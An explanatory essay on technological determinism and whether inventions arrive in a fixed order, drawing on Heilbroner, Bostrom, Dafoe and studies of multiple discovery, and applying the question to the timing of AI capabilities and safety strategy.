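# Technological Determinism and the Order of Inventions in AI Strategy

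## What technological determinism claims

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes the society that uses it. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists, and historians have defended, mocked and qualified that claim ever since. The argument now has practical stakes because anyone planning for advanced AI has to take some view on whether people can choose which systems to build and when. Some writers on AI think people have little real choice.

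The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, hold a blunt version of this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, even if people put barriers in its way.

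Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody can make a telescope, for example, before someone has learned to grind lenses. A technology tree is a diagram of these dependencies, and Barnett and colleagues think people discover its shape and have no say in it. As evidence, they cite independent inventors who reached the same result at nearly the same time, such as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who in 1886 both found the process that still smelts the world's aluminium. They also cite societies that developed similar technologies and institutions without contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and a professional army.

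They also argue from incentives. When a technology offers a large advantage and has no good substitute, they expect somebody to build it, and they think bans can only delay it. Their main example is AI that replaces workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, so they expect full automation to outcompete tools that assist people in the long run. They welcome this and want to hasten it.

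The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. The Aztec comparison lists things that two civilisations both ended up with, but it gives no evidence about the order in which either acquired them, which is part of the main claim. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism outright. The blogger keller, a self-described technodeterminist, accepts much of the picture in *Water Above the Ocean*, but objects that Barnett and colleagues argue at length that technology determines outcomes and hardly at all that the outcome will be good.

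### Five claims that travel together

Statements like "it will come anyway" usually bundle several claims about a capability:

- Obtaining: somebody will eventually have it.
- Order: it will arrive at a fixed place in the sequence of inventions. The general form of this is the fixed-sequence thesis, that technologies would arrive in roughly the same order in any history in which people kept developing them.
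- Timing: it will arrive at a predictable date.
- Adoption: people will use it widely.
- Foresight: people can work out its effects in advance.

The picture phone shows how these differ. Kevin Kelly, who writes the technology blog The Technium, saw a working one at the 1964 New York World's Fair and tells its history in *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*. An artist sketched the device in 1878, two years after the telephone patent. The German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938. AT&T put commercial sets in New York phone booths after the fair, never got much beyond 500 paying subscribers, and dropped the product ten years later. Forty-five years after the fair, Kelly was making video calls to his daughter in Shanghai over Skype.

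So the obtaining claim held for the picture phone, but the order claim need not have held. The German and American sets came before the home computer, but if neither organisation had developed a picture phone, the first one might well have been a program running on a home computer. People get the capability in both histories, but at different points in the sequence.

Even if the order was fixed, and the telephone and television both had to come before the picture phone, an admirer of the 1878 sketch who knew this could not have predicted that a prototype was sixty years away. By 1964 the timing was easy to predict. Visitors to the fair expected picture phones any day, and AT&T installed them, but they failed to catch on. Adoption came much later, most visibly in the pandemic of 2020, when offices and schools moved onto video calls. A forecaster in 1964 who correctly expected everyone to have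 a picture phone could easily have missed its use for work and school, since the magazine illustration Kelly remembers showed a family gathered round the screen for a chat.

Saying that inventions come in a fixed order also differs in kind from saying that their dates are predictable. A fixed order is one that other choices would not have changed, whereas a predictable date is only one that someone could have known in advance, and it may still depend on people's choices. For example, a forecaster may know the date of an invention because she knows what people will choose to fund.

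Kelly distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In the weak sense, an invention is inevitable if someone will eventually make it once. He thinks this is true of almost everything, including jetpacks and cats that glow in the dark. In the strong sense, an invention must come to dominate at least its own area of technology, with a momentum that passing social preferences cannot divert. Kelly calls the weak sense trivial, which seems right for consumer goods but may not be for weapons, since an engineered pathogen could do its damage even if only one person ever used it.

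The most careful version of the obtaining claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and material constraints. He reasons that neglecting a line of research only delays the capability it would have produced. People may still reach that capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

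Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues, for example because of a permanent and successful ban. Someone could also accept the conjecture but deny its condition, by holding that research will effectively stop before people have finished.

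The conjecture is weaker than it looks. It concerns capabilities and leaves open which technologies will supply them, whereas Barnett and colleagues predict the technologies themselves. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time and place, or not at all, with a slow trickle of invention instead. He adds that the results of obtaining all the capabilities may depend on the order in which people obtain them, and that having a capability does not mean using it. Because the conjecture sets no date, it cannot be refuted by pointing to a capability that people have not yet obtained. That makes it a poor guide to the next twenty years, the period most AI strategists care about.

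### Heilbroner's two questions

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the classic defence of a fixed order in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He used Marx's sentence about the mills to ask whether technology develops in a fixed sequence, and whether a given technology imposes a particular social order on the people who use it.

Heilbroner believed that technology advances in a single fixed sequence, from the hand-mill to the steam-mill, then to the hydroelectric plant and nuclear power, and that no stage could be skipped. He pointed to simultaneous invention, the absence of sudden leaps (nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700), and scientists' willingness to predict general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead. He did not consider this proof, and he knew of no empirical studies on the question.

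Heilbroner also qualified the claim in ways that later users of the idea tend to drop. He denied that a sequence yields a timetable, and he restricted the claim to societies that want to develop productive technology. He separated discovering a machine from applying it, because Hero of Alexandria had built a small steam engine in antiquity and no steam-mill followed. Hero's engine is an awkward case for a fixed order of inventions, since it appeared many centuries early. But Heilbroner's thesis covers only technologies that work economically and that an industry is able to make, so it excludes the engine, which was a toy. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves the order of first inventions much looser than the order of industries.

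Heilbroner was more cautious about social order. He thought technology determines what kind of workers a society needs and what supervision they require. Craftsmen could work at home in their own hours, while factory hands had to turn up when the machinery started. But he thought technology does not determine politics, since the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries. Marx would have been closer to the truth, in his view, if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". Other causes can also produce the same effects as technology. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, although engineers liked to credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices.

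For these reasons he recommended what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He applied the phrase only to the influence of machines on social relations, so quoting it as his view of the sequence of inventions understates how deterministic he thought that sequence was. He expected the computer to bring technicians and bureaucrats, but declined to say whether the society they worked in would be capitalist or communist.

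Heilbroner also thought technological determinism was a problem specific to a period of history when markets had unleashed technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On that view, technology seems autonomous only while the public lacks control over it. Barnett and colleagues attach no such condition to their stream metaphor.

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. In a doctoral thesis, MacIntyre (2015) treats determinism as the conjunction of two logically independent claims, which he calls inexorability and autonomy, so an argument for one does not establish the other.

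### Determinists, constructivists and the question of scale

Other writers of the period went further than Heilbroner. Jacques Ellul wrote of "la technique", the steady takeover of life by whatever is functional, in which people still choose but under pressure from what the situation demands. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", with human beings as its cogs, and Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on determinism, described this history in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

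Technological determinism is compatible with people making choices. Winner gives the example, quoted in The Technium, of the Sámi reindeer herders of Sevettijärvi in Finland, who deliberately replaced dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. The change remade the ecological and social relationships on which their traditional culture depended, a result the herders neither chose nor intended.

Later scholars thought this was bad history. Constructivism is the view, argued from close historical study, that people's choices, interests and ideas shape which technologies they build and in what form. In the archives of actual inventions, constructivists found people with rival plans, many dead ends, and no early agreement about what a bicycle or an aeroplane should look like. They also worried, on moral grounds, that if everyone repeats that a technology is coming regardless, the people who build it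 have an excuse and citizens stop imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that a naive model of what people can change doesn't help citizens either, because it directs their effort to places where the system will cancel it out.

Constructivists won the argument in university departments. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, write that science and technology studies has "conclusively rejected" determinism, which they define as the idea that technology alone shapes society. Heilbroner had already disowned that idea in his opening paragraph, and rejecting it does not refute the fixed-sequence thesis. Dafoe recalls his teachers at Cornell telling him that determinism was a "critic's term", a straw man that no serious person held.

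His response was to sort out the views that people do hold. Under "technological politics", people pursue political aims through design, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. "Technological momentum" is the inertia a system acquires once people have invested in it; spread-out American cities, for example, now more or less require cars. Winner also stressed unintended consequences, which neither structure nor choice controls and which repeatedly surprise people. A fourth view points to long-run trends that seem to continue whatever individuals attempt, such as the rising speed of transport, or Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip. Only these trends come close to what Barnett and colleagues assert. Accepting that the boulevards served a political aim, for example, does not commit a person to any claim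 about the order of inventions.

Dafoe calls it a robust finding that scholars who study decisions up close reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study centuries reach determinist ones. Thomas Misa had reported the same pattern in 1988 after reviewing work by historians, philosophers and sociologists. He found that machines appeared as causes in macro-level studies but never in micro-level ones. The pattern does not show which side is right, and it might arise because people who already lean towards determinism prefer to study long periods.

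Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, each at its own scale, and compares them to researchers studying waves. Some explain waves by wind, others by thrown stones, and an eccentric colleague notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss his observation because he can't offer a mechanism. For history, the mechanism Dafoe proposes is military and economic competition, which favours societies that adopt effective technologies.

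Over centuries, a five-year delay is negligible, and the order of inventions can count as "roughly the same" even if many inventions close in time swap places. But for someone trying to finish safety work before a dangerous AI system arrives, five years may be most of the time they could hope to gain. A person can therefore consistently be a determinist about centuries and think that a few people's decisions matter enormously this decade. Dafoe seems to hold both views, since he explained his move to DeepMind partly by how much depends, at pivotal moments, on the ideas and character of the people present.

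### From "it will come anyway" to "how dangerous is it?"

Some people conclude from all this that strategy should ignore whether a capability will arrive and ask only how dangerous it will be. Written out, the inference needs something like these steps:

1. As long as AI research continues, somebody will obtain the capability.
2. Nobody can change when it arrives, or what arrives before it, by enough to matter.
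3. Once it exists, people will adopt it widely, because those who refuse will lose out to those who do not.
4. There is no point in deliberating about what nobody can change.
5. People can judge in advance how dangerous the capability will be, and can prepare accordingly.
6. So the useful question is how dangerous it will be, and whether or when to build it is not worth asking.

Premise 1 applies Bostrom's conjecture to a single case. Premise 2 covers both order and timing, and the argument depends mostly on it. Bostrom does not support this premise, since he expects order to affect the results. Barnett and colleagues do not fully support it either, because they grant that barriers cause delay, and their call to speed up automation makes sense only if its date can change.

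Premises 2 and 5 are also in tension. How dangerous a capability is will often depend on what people already have when it arrives. For example, an engineered virus is a smaller threat to a population with a vaccine in stock. Judging how dangerous a capability will be therefore often requires asking what will arrive before it, and if people can influence that, the question of order arises again.

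## How prerequisites constrain the order of inventions

Prerequisites are the best reason to expect inventions to come in a particular order. Heilbroner treated simultaneous invention and the absence of technological leaps as signs of a sequence. He suggested three possible causes: people's knowledge, their skill at making things, and the ability of other industries to make matching changes.

People can't build an invention before someone has the knowledge it requires. Heilbroner thought that advances in science from the mid-nineteenth century onward made electrical, chemical, aeronautical, electronic, nuclear and space technology possible in turn. But knowledge only limits what people can build, and medieval Europeans knew enough to build more advanced machines than the hand-mill. As Heilbroner admitted in a footnote, the explanation also leaves open why knowledge arrives in stages. He cautiously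 suggested that science had developed in roughly the same order in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and modern Europe. But Arab scholars read the Greeks and Europeans read both, so these are not four independent cases.

Building a steam engine takes manufacturing skill as well as knowledge. An engine needs large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton, who manufactured steam engines in eighteenth-century Britain, had trouble fitting a piston to a cylinder. Hero could make a single steam toy without solving this problem, but an engine that did useful work at a reasonable cost required a metalworking trade and the beginnings of a machine-tool industry. Heilbroner's example of a machine attempted too early is the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century and never finished.

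Other industries also have to change their products and processes to fit a new machine, which Heilbroner called "technological congruence", using a borrowed phrase. Their ability to do so depends on how finely a society divides its labour, which depends in turn on how much capital it has slowly accumulated. This requirement constrains whole industries much more than first inventions, since an inventor can often build one working model from parts that no supplier yet makes in quantity.

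Heilbroner warned that reasoning of this kind easily mistakes "after" for "because of". Barnett and colleagues, for example, use the telescope as their example of an invention that had to wait for lens grinding. But Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1300, and the telescope appeared in the Netherlands only around 1608. The early lenses may well not have been good enough, but if a further prerequisite is added whenever an invention comes late, no late invention can count against the claim that inventions arrive promptly once their prerequisites are in place.

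### What a technology tree fixes

In mathematical terms, a technology tree is a partial order, meaning that it fixes which technology comes first in some pairs but not in others. Lens grinding has to come before the telescope, but neither the telescope nor the steam engine is a prerequisite for the other, so those two could come in either order. The fixed-sequence thesis, read strictly, requires a total order, which ranks every pair.

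Suppose six technologies form two chains. The metalworking chain runs from casting iron to making accurate cylinders to mass-producing them. The steam chain runs from knowing how steam expands to building an economical steam engine to building a steam-mill. If none of the six depended on another, they could arrive in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders. If each chain must run in sequence but the chains are independent of each other, only 20 orders are possible, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six positions go to metalworking, and that choice determines the whole order.

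Watt's problem with the piston shows that the two chains are connected, because the engine needs accurate cylinders. Each of the 20 orders has a mirror image in which the chains swap places, and accurate cylinders come before the engine in exactly one order of each pair. The extra dependency therefore leaves 10 possible orders.

| Dependencies | Pairs fixed (of 15) | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 720 |
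| Two separate chains | 6 | 20 |
| Two chains, and the engine needs accurate cylinders | 10 | 10 |
| Total order | 15 | 1 |

One link between the chains fixes the order of four pairs of inventions, because casting iron and making accurate cylinders must both come before the engine and the mill. But mass-produced cylinders could still come before the engine, between the engine and the mill, or after both.

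Long chains of prerequisites can rule out almost every possible order of inventions and still leave a great many. Twenty technologies could be invented in about 2.4 billion billion orders if none depended on another. If they form two separate chains of ten, in which each technology requires the one before it, 184,756 orders remain. These orders need not be equally likely. If one chain is cheap to develop and well funded, the orders in which it finishes first will be much more likely than the rest.

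In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power. He is right, but those two technologies are very far apart, so a strategist can learn little from the example about the order of two technologies that are both ten years away and don't depend on each other.

### When any of several routes will do

Many capabilities need only one of several alternative prerequisites, whereas the counting above assumes that a technology needs all of its prerequisites. S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention whom Heilbroner quotes, counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive.

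A capability is more likely to be developed if there are alternative routes to it. If three independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of working within some period, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. But alternatives also put fewer constraints on the order of inventions. If a capability needs both X and Y, it must come after both, which allows two of the six possible orders of the three. If it needs only X or Y, it can come anywhere but first, which allows four orders, and neither X nor Y in particular has to precede it.

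This is why it is safer to predict capabilities, as Bostrom does, than technologies. Heilbroner used Gilfillan's counts as evidence for a sequence, arguing that inventions with the same function would not arrive in groups without a cause. There probably was a cause, perhaps a widespread wish to fly, but 21 ways of flying are hard to reconcile with his claim that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance".

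The 87.5 per cent figure also depends on the routes being independent, and often they are not. All four ways to make uranium explosive require uranium and some knowledge of nuclear fission, so if either is missing, all four fail. A prerequisite that every route shares must still come before the invention.

### Invention as recombination

The economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) argues in *Does Technology Evolve?* that technologies have prerequisites because inventors combine existing building blocks into new ones. Occasionally, inventors also harness a newly discovered natural phenomenon. In radio, for example, engineers built the amplifier in 1912 from the triode vacuum tube and other existing parts. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and further combinations led to radio transmitters and broadcasting.

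*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) simulated this process with logic circuits. Most runs started from a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is false only when both its inputs are true. At each step the program randomly wired together between two and twelve existing circuits and tested the result against a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If the new circuit performed one of these functions better than existing circuits, or with fewer components, the program kept it for use in later circuits.

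The simulation eventually produced a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. More than 10^177,554 functions have the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring had a negligible chance of producing the adder directly. The simulation reached it by first producing simpler circuits.

Circuits appeared in different orders in different runs of Arthur and Polak's simulation, and no single run produced all the most complex ones. In some runs "if A then B" came before "not A", although "not A" is simpler. In one of these runs, later circuits relied heavily on "if A then B" until simpler components displaced it. When Arthur and Polak started from "if A then B" instead of the NAND gate, they still got circuits of similar complexity. So the simulated histories reached similar capabilities by different paths. Arthur and Polak wrote the list of useful functions themselves, and they concede that real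 inventors rarely combine parts at random. The simulation is therefore evidence about what prerequisites can do on their own, not about what happened in history.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things people could make next from what they already have. He does not think it makes the future predictable. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) uses the tractor as an example. Once somebody used the engine block as the chassis, new machines and uses became possible, and Kauffman argues that nobody could have listed them, or described the market for tractors, beforehand. A determinist can reply that a sequence may be fixed even if nobody can state it in advance. That is sound, but it doesn't much help anyone who wants to plan around the sequence.

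Even a complete list of which components make which products would not determine the order of inventions. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016) assumes such a list, a predetermined recipe book much like Barnett and colleagues' technology tree. In one of its data sets, which covers 1,158 software products and the 993 development tools used to make them, a tool's usefulness relative to the others depended on how many other tools a developer already had. Two firms with the same recipe book could therefore acquire the same tools in different orders if one chose the tools that were most useful now and the other chose those that would be more useful later.

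Economists have used recombination mainly to explain the pace of invention. *The TAP equation* (2022) gives a formula based on Kauffman's idea:

$$N_{t+1} = (1-d)\,N_t + \sum_{k=2}^{N_t} p_k \binom{N_t}{k}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of objects at time $t$, $d$ is the share that disappear each period, the last bracketed term is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the existing objects, and $p_k$ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. The number of combinations grows so quickly that $N_t$ can rise much faster than exponentially.

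*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of this literature, works through a simpler version that only combines ideas in pairs. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of those are any good, people get 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield another 61 ideas. Growth looks ordinary for a few rounds, but by the sixth there are 153 million new pairs to test.

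Koppl, Devereaux, Kauffman and colleagues (2018) conclude from a similar model that an industrial revolution would happen "with probability one" after a very long period of slow change. Even if they are right, their conclusion is about how many goods people have. The model does not determine which goods come first, so it cannot support a fixed sequence.

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) gives a reason to doubt that prerequisites fix the order of inventions. It argues that potential ideas are abundant, and that people's ability to turn them into usable ones ultimately limits growth. One review supposes that testing an idea costs $1 million. At that price, the entire output of the American economy in 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests, far too few to test 153 million ideas. Once a society has more ideas than it can afford to test, somebody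 has to choose which ones to try, so the order of inventions should depend more on funding decisions as the stock of ideas grows.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) also treats ideas as combinations, but in its model, as the review explains it, people sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. That would leave less for funders to decide. Such free sorting is hard to believe for the whole stock of human ideas, since just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

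### The compute window for deep learning

In AI, people have used prerequisites to argue for the dates of inventions as well as their order. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training it means adjusting those numbers in small steps, by gradient descent, so that the network makes fewer errors. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the standard way of doing this for networks with several layers. Neural networks took over computer vision only after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

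In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe argues that breakthroughs like this can't come until computing is cheap enough. They are unlikely to come much after that, because any PhD student can then experiment, and somebody will find what works.

The claim that an invention "can't come earlier" is a claim about price, and a richer lab can pay more. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. A lab willing to pay 32 times as much as its rivals can run the same experiment ten years before them, because the price takes five halvings to fall by a factor of 32. If the most any funder would risk is $100 million and a student can spend $10,000, the price must fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes a little over 13 halvings. The student could therefore pay for the experiment about 27 years after the first funder could. These numbers are made up, but they show that Dafoe's mechanism is compatible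 with a very wide range of dates for an invention.

The real window was probably narrower, because funders rarely stake huge sums on an unproven method and researchers go through many failed runs before one succeeds. Hinton's team also needed data, and used more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues presented in 2009. Still, the team needed only two consumer graphics cards, so a well-funded lab that believed in neural networks could probably have done something similar a few years sooner.

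Dafoe's argument against a long delay is convincing for anything that works at small scale. It is weaker for large models, because no student could have afforded to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Researchers can partly get around this by using scaling laws, the regular trends by which a network's errors fall as it grows, to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. But someone still has to trust the prediction enough to pay for the large experiment.

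In a more precise example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They infer the 2020 date from the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, but show no calculation. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many chips existed, but not to whether one company could have gathered enough of them in one place. The amount of computing required also depends on the methods used. OpenAI built GPT-4 on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Older methods would have needed more computing to reach the same ability, which would have made the date later. If 2020 is about right, the two-year gap fits the claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. But this is a single case, and the telescope seems to have been invented three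 centuries after it became possible.

### Demand, funding and chip design

The window argument takes the falling price of computing as given, but a constructivist would object that it also resulted from people's choices. Gamers paid for graphics cards, which do many simple calculations at once, and neural networks happen to need the same kind of computation. In 2007 NVIDIA released software that let programmers use its cards for work other than graphics. If chip companies had invested in faster conventional processors instead of graphics cards, or if fewer people had wanted to play video games, AlexNet might have come years later.

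Some inventions have had their technical prerequisites in place but lacked demand. Heilbroner describes how manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

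Arthur and Polak found much the same in their simulation. When they gave the program a short list of useful functions that led towards adding numbers, it built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With a broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. They then removed the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit, from the short list. The program ran for a million steps without finding a circuit that could add two 2-bit numbers. It could still combine the same components, but because the full adder no longer counted as useful, the program didn't keep the parts it needed for the larger circuit.

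A determinist can answer that computing had many buyers, including armies, banks and scientists, so its price would have fallen even if any one of them had lost interest. That seems right for computing in general, but it is less convincing for chips that do thousands of calculations at once, because games were their main early market. So the objection barely weakens the claim that somebody would eventually have trained large neural networks, but it makes the dates look much less fixed than Dafoe suggests.

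## Evidence from repeated and independent invention

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Barnett and colleagues treat it as evidence that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, regardless of who is working at the time. For example, if Charles Martin Hall had never lived, Paul Héroult would still have found the same process for producing aluminium in 1886.

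In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, and found five claimants to the steamboat and six to the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. Merton (1963) notes that people had also recognized this pattern independently, and names lawyers, engineers, and "Marxists and anti-Marxists" among them.

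Merton also hypothesized that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, although Barnett and colleagues quote this as though he had counted cases. In the passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposes that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". He thought that many scientists abandon a project when they hear that somebody else has finished it, so the record shows only one discoverer. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote that he had dropped a set of questions after seeing other authors take them up.

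Catalogues must miss many cases like Hadamard's. But Merton's hypothesis is very hard to refute, because he can say of any discovery with a single author that others would have made it too if the author hadn't announced it first.

### Measured rates

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to estimate their frequency. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists, and 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If scientists are halfway through a project on average when surveyed, this implies that about 2.5 per cent of projects are beaten to their result. Hill and Stein (2020) used the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit their results, usually in confidence,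 before they publish. These deposits let them see when two teams had been working separately on closely related proteins.

Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for new technical words that more than one paper introduced in the same year and that later papers adopted. Clancy thinks the resulting figure of 5.6 per cent is too high because some authors introduced a word in two of their own papers. He suggests 2 or 3 per cent.

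Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, looked for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side, as they do when crediting two teams with one discovery. He found 10,927 pairs, which he describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* as a tool for studying why one of two similar ideas succeeds. The pairs are much less useful for estimating how often separate teams make the same discovery. Each paper needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full, so most of the 29.3 million papers in the PubMed database may never have had a chance to qualify. Dividing the number of pairs by all 29.3 million papers gives about 0.04 per cent, but if only one paper in a hundred could have qualified, the figure would be nearly 4 per cent.

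Patents provide two further measures. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, even if somebody else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who was first. Interferences were very rare, although the office presumably missed some overlaps.

The second measure counts patents that examiners later cited when they rejected somebody else's application as not new. About 14 per cent of patents were cited this way within roughly a decade. Many of the rejected applicants narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway, so Clancy estimates that other inventors reinvented at most 8 per cent of patented inventions. That estimate may include people who copied, and it leaves out anyone who found the earlier patent and gave up.

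Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) gives a much higher figure. Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for rivals. He found some kind of independent rival effort for 105 of them. In 72 cases, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

| Evidence | Denominator | Rate of multiples |
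|---|---|---|
| Scientists who report being beaten to a result | 1,947 scientists | About 2.5% per project |
| Teams solving the same protein | Proteins deposited, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical words | 3,488 words | 5.6%, probably too high |
| Papers habitually cited in pairs | 29.3 million papers | About 0.04%, certainly too low |
| Patent interferences | 6.3 million successful applications | 0.02% |
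| Patents that blocked a later application | 1.4 million patents | At most 8% in a decade |
| Famous inventions, any rival effort | About 190 inventions | 55% |
| Famous inventions, rival success or near-success | About 190 inventions | 38% |

Potter and Clancy both attribute much of the gap to importance, because more people work on a problem if they can see that solving it will matter. Hill and Stein found that the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Wikipedia's timeline, meanwhile, includes only inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect.

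But fame also makes rival inventors easier to find. Historians have searched the archives for people who anticipated Edison, and patent lawyers had good reason to look for them while he was alive. Nobody searches this way for people who anticipated a minor invention, such as an improved hinge. Potter doubts that anyone could repeat his exercise with minor inventions, because people mostly don't write about them.

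The results also depend on who counts as a rival inventor. Potter includes people who only described a device, as long as the mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 for something like the transistor, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own, but Potter thinks he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. His patent suggests that the idea was fairly obvious, but not that someone else could have built a transistor in 1948 if Bell Labs hadn't. Two German physicists in Paris are better evidence for that, because they independently made one within months of the Americans.

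A rough estimate that the inventor Danny Hillis gave Kelly shows how much the definition of an invention can change the count. Hillis guessed that tens of thousands of people might think of the same possibility, that fewer than one in ten of them would imagine how to achieve it, and that about one in ten of those would work out the details. Only a tenth of that last group would get a design to work for long. Somebody who counts ideas will therefore find multiples nearly everywhere, far more than somebody who counts only working machines.

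Kelly considers scientists' own experience the strongest evidence that multiple discovery is everywhere. In Hagstrom's survey, 63 per cent said that others had beaten them to a result at least once. This is compatible with the 2.5 per cent figure, because a scientist who faces a 2.5 per cent risk on each of 40 projects has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one race (1 − 0.975^40). Losing a race at some point can therefore be normal for a scientist even if very few projects are races.

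### Many multiples and many misses

Even a long list of multiples is compatible with people missing a large share of possible discoveries. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a simple model. Suppose that a field contains a large number of possible discoveries, that scientists come upon them independently and at random, and that all are equally easy to find. If scientists find each one λ times on average, the chance that they find a particular one exactly $k$ times follows the Poisson distribution:

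$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Price set λ, the average number of times each discovery is made, to 1. The chance that nobody makes a given discovery is then $e^{-1}$, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also about 37 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for two or more.

| Average finds per discovery (λ) | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more finders | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
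|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Historians can observe only the discoveries that somebody made, so the evidence should be compared with the last column. Potter's 38 per cent corresponds to a λ of about 0.9, which implies that inventors missed 41 per cent of the possibilities. The rate of roughly 3 per cent that Clancy reports for ordinary science would imply that scientists missed 94 per cent. For multiples to be the norm, as Merton supposed, λ would have to be well above 1.

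Catalogues of multiples give another way to estimate λ, because the model predicts λ/3 triples for every pair. Merton's list has between three and four pairs for each triple, which puts λ a little below 1. Kelly uses data of this kind to argue that inventions are inevitable. The psychologist Dean Simonton had combined several catalogues into 1,546 cases and found that the numbers of pairs, triples and larger groups followed a Poisson distribution. Kelly concludes from this that who finds what is essentially random. That may be right, but if λ is near 1, chance also largely determines whether anybody finds a given thing.

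Price's assumption that all discoveries are equally easy to find is clearly false. Suppose that half are obscure, with a λ of 0.1, and half are obvious, with a λ of 3. Then 77 per cent of the discoveries people make are multiples, but people miss 48 per cent of all possible discoveries, and nearly all of those are obscure. So Merton could be right about the discoveries in the history books even if a great many others are never made.

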